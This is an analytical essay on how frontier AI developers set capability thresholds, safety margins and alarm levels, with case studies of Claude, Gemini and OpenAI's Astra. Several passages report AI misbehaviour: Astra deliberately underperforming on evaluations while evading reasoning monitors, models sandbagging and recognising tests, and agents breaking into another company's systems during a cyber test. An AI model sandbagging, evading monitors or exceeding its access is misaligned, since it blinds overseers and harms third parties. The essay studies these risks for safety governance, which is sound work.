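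Anthropic's current policy does have numbers for one danger, AI that automates AI research. A model can cross this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Cost also has a true zero, so this multiple of five works rather like a safety factor. If the cost of such a model halved every six months (an illustrative rate), the tripwire would fire about 14 months before the model cost the same as the staff. Google's nearest equivalent requires "approximately comparable" costs, which leaves less warning.

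The other way to cross Anthropic's threshold depends on the speed of progress. The company must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, and it must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase. The normal rate is both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so a normal ninefold yearly increase in effective compute would become an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity may not be enough to double the rate, because twice the input may yield less than twice the progress.

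The words "or expect" provide a margin in time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic used them in November 2026, when it determined that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Google's level for accelerated research requires that a model "has been used" to speed up AI development and that progress has substantially accelerated as a result. Without an earlier alert, that tripwire can only fire after the acceleration.

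Even a numerical threshold had to be revised repeatedly, and Anthropic concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". In July 2026 the company clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if AI tripled the speed of research while other obstacles cut it to a third, the overall rate would stay the same and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue rather than accelerate. That is plausible while the obstacles last, but if they disappeared quickly, progress could triple in speed with little warning.

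### Why AI has no safety factor

A fixed factor such as 1.5 or 100 works under conditions that engineers and toxicologists mostly have and AI developers mostly lack.

| Condition | Engineers | Toxicologists | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scale with a true zero | Force | Dose | Only for related quantities, such as compute and cost |
| Failures to learn from | Tests and accidents | Animal studies and some human cases | No case of the severe harms in question |
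| A danger that does not react to the limit | Mostly | Mostly | No, because attackers and developers adapt |
| Stable surroundings | Often | Partly, since other chemicals can add to the harm | No, because defences and other models change |

The most basic problem is the lack of a unit for measuring capability. *General capability*, a forum essay, goes through the available scales and finds a flaw in each. A person who gets six questions out of ten right is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. Chess-style ratings have a real meaning, since equal steps in rating correspond to a 50%, 73% and 88% chance of beating an opponent, but they describe only who beats whom. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, resembles an IQ scale. Its intervals come from modelling assumptions, so a gain of 15 points near the top need not be the same improvement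 as a gain of 15 lower down, and a safety margin of 15 points would have no fixed meaning.

Different scales can also rank the same models differently. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models on pretraining loss and on a score of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 because o1 had improved in the second stage of training. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

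The limits in Pachocki's proposal for common limits would have to be precise. According to the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects transformative capabilities when models reach a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, a range whose ends are only 3% apart. If one company's models divide the same text into 10% more pieces than another's, a model that would score 0.70 under the second company's method would score about 0.64 under the first's. That is well below the range, although the model predicts the text equally well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki had already acknowledged the difficulty of comparing laboratories.

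The lack of a failure record matters just as much, because developers cannot check whether a 6× buffer would have been generous or far too small. Even measurements below the danger line are becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

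AI models also differ from steel cables in that people who want to misuse a model look for ways around its limits, and they can spend longer on it than the testers did. Google therefore tests more conservatively for misuse than for automated research. It does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does itself, so it can use its own progress as evidence of what its models can do. A single safety factor for all dangers would therefore be too large for research, too small for misuse, or both. Models may also adapt. Anthropic cites AI's growing ability to detect and manipulate tests as one reason it cannot promise always to meet its own recommendations on misalignment.

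Developers may change their behaviour in response to a numerical limit, whereas the properties of aluminium don't depend on the safety factor of 1.5 chosen for aircraft. Kaplan warns that a company could avoid a limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays just as strong. Larsen and colleagues make the same point with a joke example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its predictions would score worse on ordinary text, but it would be no less dangerous. Kaplan also expects that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more of the second, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment.

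Finally, the danger line depends on a model's surroundings. Google recommends only moderately strict security for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because automated defences might limit the damage if someone stole one. It also considers what other public models can already do. A company that set a fixed factor would have to keep revising it to account for events that its own tests do not measure.

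Developers can still set numerical margins for quantities that have units and start from zero, such as time, money and compute. A company could require its testers to spend ten times as long on elicitation as it expects a typical attacker to. The 10 would be a guess, as the toxicologists' 100 originally was, but others could see it and argue about it.

### Would a limit on risk work better?

Another way to get a number is to start from the harm rather than the model and limit the risk itself, as aviation regulators do. Koessler and colleagues think such risk thresholds are more principled because they refer directly to what people want to prevent. These thresholds also let a company compare dangers. If it accepts a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster from one source and a one in 100 chance of an equally bad disaster from another, it should be able to explain why.

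Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold takes several steps, and each needs an estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a society will accept an added risk of one in 1,000 a year that a novice uses a model to carry out a severe biological attack, and that 20 novices a year would try. The model may then raise each novice's chance of success by at most one in 20,000. If 200 would try, the limit is one in 200,000. If checks on orders of synthetic DNA then stopped nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the limit would return to one in 20,000.

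No feasible trial could show that a model meets such a limit. Toxicologists use the rule that if *n* trials produce no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. By that rule, the trial would need about 60,000 novices, all of whom failed. If 153 novices tried and none succeeded, their true chance of success could still be nearly 2%, which at 20 attempts a year would mean a yearly risk of about one in three. A company that adopted the one in 1,000 limit would have to infer from easier tests whether it met the limit, and most of the uncertainty would be in that inference.

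The main objection to risk thresholds is that the risks are hard to estimate, which is why Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. The number of people who would try to cause harm with a model is especially hard to estimate, because it depends on motives that no laboratory can test. A numerical estimate can also seem more precise than it is. A board that reads "one in 1,000" may not notice that the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. OpenAI does estimate the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its governance framework does not set a maximum acceptable probability. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

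Those who favour numbers can reply that a verbal threshold requires the same estimates but leaves them unstated. Nobody can decide whether a model would "significantly" help an attacker without some idea of how many attackers there are and how likely they are to succeed. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because data are limited and the technology is changing quickly. They propose specific thresholds for dangers ranging from weapons to discrimination.

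Larsen and colleagues also think that a concrete limit on pretraining loss, despite its faults, is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. A company under commercial pressure can probably persuade itself that an argument is strong enough more easily than it can persuade itself that a loss of 0.67 is above a limit of 0.68. They still rank such a limit below other proposals for slowing AI development, and would use it as one component among several.

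The reply about hidden estimates seems right to me, but it is a stronger argument for publishing the estimates than for setting a single binding limit.

Outsiders could check whether an alert threshold was early enough if a policy gave ranges for the number of likely attackers, the expected rate of progress and the time until the next assessment. Koessler and colleagues add that regulators, rather than companies, are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk the public should bear. A company can estimate how likely its model is to contribute to a disaster, but the people who would suffer from that disaster have had no say in how much risk the company accepts.

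## What did AI companies do when models came near their thresholds?

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a model that might have crossed one of their capability thresholds, but their tests could not show whether it had. Their policies gave almost no numerical margins, so staff had to decide how much doubt was enough to start the safeguards. Staff usually started them without proof that the model was dangerous.

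### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3, the third level, mainly addressed the risk that people with fairly modest resources and expertise would use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had passed the threshold that required them. Anthropic later explained that some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but that it was very unsure whether they had passed it. In such cases it applied the safeguards.

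To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It found this feasible at a reasonable cost, which must have made caution easier to choose. Anthropic could turn on the safeguards and keep offering the model while it studied whether the model needed them.

Anthropic also released a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, under ASL-3. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, an essay on LessWrong, supports that decision but argues that Anthropic's process is breaking down and is not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

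### OpenAI's preparations in 2025

In June 2025, as its models approached its "High" threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity six months later. It tests its models on capture-the-flag exercises, which require breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models*. If scores had kept rising at that pace, they would have reached 100% in about six weeks, and the exercises could not have measured further progress.

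From December 2025, OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach the High level. In February 2026, only about two months later, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

### Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks in November 2025, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had before it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two sets of challenges at the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set, but none of the 13 in the newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, and kept its protections in place as a precaution.

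To interpret such scores, Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. It asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers and how much of the work AI could foreseeably automate. The scores were then meant to indicate how much cheaper a model would make a similar attack. The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to Google's model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents.

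Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not.

Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold, although it outscored Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and did about as well on virology questions. In the meantime, Google had revised its framework to focus more on expected real-world harm and less on ability alone. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save trained users time in chemistry and biology, but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Google kept these protections on as well.

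### Astra, from first suspicion to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. It told the public the next day. A model reaches this level if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model even during development.

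OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, limits on the networks and tools the model could reach, and stronger encryption of its weights. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a small-scale rule-out standard because staff don't need proof of a problem before they stop the work.

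Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. But the threshold caused only part of the slowdown. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face incident, in which its models, acting as agents in a cyber test, broke into another company's systems. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical, and it had no warning from a threshold before the incident.

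Over the next few weeks, OpenAI gathered stronger evidence about Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and also found and used two flaws that were not publicly known.

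In tests led by experts, Astra also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

By then OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place and restarted a large training run that it had paused. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get around its training, compared with 59% for Sol. At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models also had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use inside the company before more staff could work with them.

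OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught when testers pushed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to behave this way. Still, a model that did so unprompted could appear to be safely below a threshold that it had crossed.

### Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Mythos

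In July 2026, Helen King, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, said the company would not launch a model that had reached a critical level without appropriate protections. She added that no model had reached such a level yet, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

Less than three months later, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts at first. It also gave the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model.

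Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached critical levels. It was more confident about automated research. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the whole research process, although AI had begun to automate parts of it. Google first limited access to trusted users, who could look for problems while few people could misuse the model. However, about two weeks of use by a small group of experts could reveal little about how determined attackers would behave once anyone could use it.

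Anthropic had taken a similar approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted to a small number of trusted organisations. It judged that a Mythos model fell short of its higher biology threshold, which concerns new weapons, but added protections anyway. Hürriyet Daily News reports that in June 2026 the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos and Fable models that were already public.

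Google and Anthropic both kept or added protections for models they had judged to be below a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) says its standard approach includes applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. If a company does this routinely, the exact position of the threshold matters less for safeguards that are easy to add, such as filters, but it still matters for disruptive ones, such as a pause in training.

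### Who has to prove what?

A rule-out standard puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the opposite standard, developers would not have needed safeguards until somebody showed that a model had crossed the threshold, so the same evidence would have required different decisions.

| Case | If the developer must rule the threshold out | If somebody must prove it crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology | Safeguards start in May 2025 | No safeguards required |
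| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, weapons | Safeguards start, then become optional after more analysis | No safeguards required |
| Astra, cybersecurity | Safeguards start in early August 2026 | Safeguards start about 25 days later |
| Gemini 4 Argon, critical levels | Safeguards start before wide release | No safeguards required |

Google's framework refers to ruling out a capability for only some of its levels, but in practice the company applies this standard more widely. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google wrote that it allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached any critical level, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards.

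Later evidence resolved the doubt about two of the models in the table, placing Deep Think below the threshold and Astra above it. Two cases are too few to show how often such doubts are justified, but they do show that "cannot rule out" was not just a polite way of admitting that a model had crossed the line.

The 13 challenges that Gemini 3 Pro failed illustrate why the burden of proof matters. Suppose a company set its threshold at a 10% success rate on challenges like these and wanted 95% confidence that a model was below it. Google has published no such figure. By the formula used in toxicology studies when no animals fall ill, a model that fails all 13 could still have a true success rate of up to 21%, so the company could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. To rule that out, it would need to see 29 failures in a row.

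Proving that the model was above 10% would take at least four successes out of 13, because a model at exactly 10% would get three or more about 13% of the time. With three or fewer successes, neither side could prove that the model was above or below 10%, so whether safeguards started would depend only on which side had the burden of proof.

Each burden of proof also implies a view about which mistake is worse. A developer that adds safeguards only when it is 95% sure that a model has crossed the threshold is treating unneeded safeguards as 19 times as bad as missing ones. If it instead adds them unless it is 95% sure that the model has *not* crossed, it is treating missing safeguards as 19 times as bad as unneeded ones. For biological weapons, the second view is much easier to defend, at least when the safeguard is a filter.

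### The zone of ambiguity

A company could narrow the range of inconclusive results by using more challenges. In the illustrative example, 300 challenges would leave only success rates between about 7% and 13% in doubt. But more challenges would not show whether a model that passes the test is dangerous in the real world. Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" comes mainly from this uncertainty about real-world danger, which neither quick biology tests nor slower laboratory trials have settled.

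Suppose that, on the illustrative scale from 0 to 100, quick tests can show a model is safe only if it scores below 50, and a laboratory trial can show it is dangerous only if it scores above 85. A company whose models gain 2 points a month would spend 17.5 months between the two. During that time, safeguards would apply to all of its models under a rule-out standard, but to none if somebody had to prove danger first. A six-month trial that cleared a model at 60 would provide little evidence about the company's newest model, which would be at 72 by the time the trial ended.

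Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would also persuade others to act. If a model crossed one, the company would start its own safeguards and use the evidence to argue that other developers and governments should do the same. The zone of ambiguity undermined this plan because Anthropic found that doubt, though enough reason to restrict its own model, made a weak case for action across the industry. Governments usually expect evidence of danger before they impose costs on many companies, so the burden of proof is reversed outside the company.

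A rule-out standard is also harder to keep when the safeguards are very demanding. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 alone, but it warned that it might not be able to do the same with higher levels. It cited a RAND report, which found that security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". If a company had promised such security unless it could rule out a threshold, an inconclusive test might force it to stop work. Anthropic changed its policy before it reached that point, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

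### The trouble with waiting for a finished weapon

Critics of the companies' thresholds point out that if a threshold is defined by a finished weapon, a developer can always say that no model has crossed it yet. A model may explain the science correctly but leave out a practical detail. If a later model supplies the detail, the developer can say that a novice would still lack the laboratory skills. Nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the question, so the first conclusive evidence that a model had crossed the threshold might be an attack.

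Google's finding on weapons was loosely worded. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro gave accurate and "occasionally actionable" information but "generally" failed to offer instructions that were new, complete or detailed enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. This may well have been right, and the outside testers broadly agreed. But a future model could improve a great deal before anyone had to admit that "generally" no longer applied.

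The criticism has less force in cybersecurity, because testers can safely build working attacks. OpenAI could let Astra do this in a controlled environment and report the flaws to the software's maintainers. That is a large part of why OpenAI could move from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion in under four weeks, while the question in biology remains unsettled after more than a year.

A rule-out standard also helps, since missing evidence then becomes a reason for safeguards. It doesn't solve the problem completely, because the developer still decides when it has ruled the threshold out. An outside reviewer with the power to disagree would be a better check than tighter wording.

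### Earlier warnings and their limits

Another remedy is to define lower levels that a model must pass on the way to the dangerous one, as Google does with its alert thresholds and tracked capability levels. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, goes further by proposing to track "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that a model needs before it can have a dangerous one. It would group these into zones by how close they are to the final capability, and have developers share their findings with government AI safety institutes.

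A simple calculation shows why testing each step of a task can give earlier warning than testing only the whole task. Suppose, for illustration, that making a weapon takes five steps, and that a model helps a novice succeed at each step half the time. If the steps are independent, the novice completes all five only about 3% of the time. In a trial with 13 such novices, there is about a two-in-three chance that none would complete all five, and the developer might conclude that the model was harmless. Tests of the separate steps would show clear progress. If success at each step then rose from 50% to 80%, the chance of completing all five would jump from 3% to 33%, with little warning for a developer who had watched only for the finished weapon.

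By the same arithmetic, precursors can also raise false alarms. If the model helped novices reach a 90% success rate on four steps but only 1% on the fifth, most of the precursors would look alarming while the overall chance of success stayed below 1%. The fifth step could be hands-on laboratory work, for example. Many precursors are also useful in ordinary science. A model that can work out why a virology experiment failed can help vaccine researchers, so strict safeguards at that level would mostly affect people who mean no harm.

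It is also hard to know which precursors to watch. A model might reach a dangerous capability by a route nobody had listed, and the lack of warning signs would falsely reassure its developer. Each added level gives developers another threshold to argue about, though they have less reason to argue if the response to a low level is mild, such as more testing or a confidential report to a government institute.

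Warnings can become less informative when they keep recurring. Google's cyber alert threshold fired for four models in the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, none of which reached the critical level. By the fourth, an alert gave little indication of how much closer the danger was. Google's harder set of challenges could in principle measure the remaining distance, but a score of zero out of 13 doesn't show whether a model came close to solving any of them.

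Developers also have to use the time that a warning gives them. OpenAI had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, about six months before it suspected that Astra was Critical. It strengthened its protections against misuse with each release during those months, but its own research systems were less ready. On 18 August, eleven days after the announcement about Astra, OpenAI still had a significant number of projects on hold because it had not finished moving them to environments secure enough for the model.

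## How much margin do test errors, false alarms and fast progress use up?

A developer can act only on test results, and only after running the tests. It therefore has to respond while the measured score is still below the level at which safeguards must be working, much as a nuclear plant's trip setpoint sits below its safety limit. The developer can calculate the size of this gap with an error budget.

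On the scale from 0 to 100, the cost-ratio rule gave a tripwire of 62 for a danger line between 60 and 80. Safeguards must be running by the time the model's true level reaches 62. Subtracting the three allowances in the table from 62 gives the alarm level, the measured score at which the developer has to start installing them. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Allowance | How it arises | Points | Alarm level after subtracting it |
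|---|---|---|---|
| Test noise | 1.645 times a standard deviation of 3 | 4.9 | 57.1 |
| Incomplete elicitation | Ability that testers fail to draw out | 5 | 52.1 |
| Growth | 2 points a month, over three months between tests and two months to install safeguards | 10 | 42.1 |

The alarm has to sound at a measured 42.1, barely above the lower bound of 40. The allowances use up 19.9 of the 22 points between the strongest model in safe use and the tripwire.

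The developer adds the allowances in full, as with the margin under the EU's code. The square-root method would give a total of only 12.2 and an alarm level of 49.8.

Growth makes up half of the total, and the developer has several ways to reduce it. Testing every month instead of every three months saves 4 illustrative points, and preparing the safeguards in advance, so that staff can switch them on at once, saves another 4. Together, these changes raise the alarm level to 50.1. Stopping development while installing safeguards also saves the second 4 points, but it delays the model. OpenAI did something like this when it paused much of its work on Astra. Running four times as many tests halves the noise but saves only 2.5 points, and the model's growth cancels that saving if the extra tests take more than about five weeks.

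The budget also depends heavily on the pace of progress. If the illustrative model gains 2.4 points a month instead of 2, the alarm level falls to about 40. At 4 points a month it falls to 32.1, low enough that models people have already used without severe harm would set off the alarm.

Adding up allowances in this way is cautious. If the tests are accurate and one is run just as the model reaches 42.1, the safeguards will be working when the model is at about 46, eight months before it reaches 62.

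### How noisy are real tests?

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes on software tasks that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares two models that Anthropic released two and a half months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its time horizon might have been barely longer than the estimate for Opus 4.5, or about 13 times as long.

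Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks, that testers had often guessed how long those would take a person, and that the best models were close to completing every task. The results were therefore noisiest for the most capable models, which tripwires are meant to detect.

The interval spans about 3.6 doublings. Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, so the interval covers nearly two years of progress, and one standard deviation equals roughly six months of progress. At the illustrative pace of 2 points a month, six months is 12 points, so the allowance for noise would have to be about 20 points instead of 4.9, and a developer with such a test could not use the budget above.

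More testing would not remove all of this error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. If the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every time horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts that people failed would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

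A mistake about how long tasks take humans affects two models in much the same way, so it largely cancels out when testers compare them. Developers therefore know how fast models are improving better than they know how capable any one model is. This is a reason to define tripwires relative to an earlier model, as in METR's suggestion that less advanced developers compare their models with ones already in wide use. But the estimated doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

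### A trial that ran into all three problems

The best evidence on whether models help beginners in a biology laboratory is the trial of 153 novices that Chan and colleagues cited, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The novices, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Both groups worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

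The participants attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four participants with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure. In cell culture, the easiest core task, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and substantial help.

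The trial was so noisy because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it needed at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had. A developer setting a tripwire should therefore plan for models that multiply success by about 2.6, the top of the interval, rather than assume they have no effect.

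The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When few people finish a trial, a developer can learn more from how far each person got than from how many finished.

The novices also probably got less help from the models than they could have. They had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so skill in asking may matter more than time spent. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make significantly fewer errors of this kind. They warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case or what models can do with extra tools.

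Model progress during the trial was perhaps the most serious problem. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before it, so they had little time to use either. The results came out on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began. By then, METR (2026) was already reviewing a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. At the illustrative pace of 2 points a month, models would gain 16 points in eight months, which is more than the budget's whole allowance for growth.

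A slow trial can still help developers interpret faster tests. If they know how well the mid-2025 models scored on quick tests and how much those models helped in the laboratory, they can use a new model's quick-test scores to better estimate how much it would help there. The estimate would be less reliable for a model that helps in a new way, such as by watching a beginner's work through a camera.

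### Models that recognise a test

The 5 points for elicitation assume that testers know roughly how much ability they miss, but they may have no good way to tell. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) reports that METR tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 with far fewer resources than the conservative level in METR's own example protocol. A developer can at least see a shortage of time or staff, and can estimate its effect by giving some tests more time and seeing how far the scores rise.

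A model that recognises a test and does worse on purpose is harder to allow for. Bova and colleagues cite experiments by Apollo Research in which leading models deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI later found that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to. More time and better tools may not raise the score of a model that is holding back, so a developer might wrongly conclude that it had elicited the model's full capabilities.

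Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several such possibilities among the limitations of its own case. Models may recognise tests more often and have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. The report argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", but none of the four claims supporting this conclusion is stronger than "unlikely" on its own.

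Four moderately strong arguments can add up to a very strong one, but only if they are independent. If each argument cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third of their previous value, four independent ones would cut them to one eighty-first of their original value. If all four relied on tests that the model could recognise, they could fail together and might provide little more evidence than one.

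In October 2026, three outside researchers at METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

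The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. The most worrying part is why they agreed. If the models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to be dangerous, the argument weakens with every new model, and it depends on capability measurements that noise and poor elicitation make unreliable. The absence of an alarm is also little reassurance if the alarm might not go off even at a higher risk.

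### When progress outruns the forecast

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. On the earlier trend, going from five hours to 12 would have taken about eight months, but Anthropic's models did it in two and a half months.

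Progress may have become about three times as fast, or noise may have exaggerated one result. A developer cannot tell which from two models, and the answer greatly affects how much margin is needed. At three times the illustrative pace, growth over five months would be 30 points and the alarm level would be 22.1. Developers should therefore base the growth allowance on a pace they think progress is unlikely to exceed, rather than on their best guess. They should also retest after a surprising result instead of waiting for the next scheduled test.

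A developer can be late to recognize that it has crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not determine that it had met its threshold for automated research until November. If the July models had already crossed it, the warning was about four months late, or 8 points at the illustrative pace. METR had extensive private data for this review, so its doubt deserves more weight than an outsider's guess.

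The previous edition of Anthropic's Risk Report, from February 2026, put the risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models at very low. METR examined that edition in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

### How should developers spread their tests?

Developers can partly make up for these errors by choosing which levels of danger to test for. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model to compare the choices. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and treat the highest level that any test detects as a lower bound on how dangerous the AI system is. They assume that a test can miss an ability the system has but never falsely detect one it lacks, so this estimate can be too low but not too high.

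Each level of danger has a sensitivity, which describes how likely the tests for that level are to detect an ability there. If the sensitivity is the same number *k* at every level, the chance that the tests find nothing between a threshold *T* and the system's true level *y* is

chance of missing the crossing = exp(−*k*(*y* − *T*)).

The chance of missing that a system has crossed the threshold shrinks as the system moves further past it, because more tests can then detect the crossing. On average, the highest level detected is about 1/*k* below the true level.

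This gives a way to check the 5 points for elicitation. On the illustrative scale, a sensitivity of 0.2 per point means that tests fall short by 5 points on average. But the shortfall would be greater than 5 points 37% of the time, so allowing for the average is not cautious, even if the developer has estimated it correctly. To cover 95% of cases, the developer would need to allow 15 points, which would lower the alarm level from 42.1 to 32.1.

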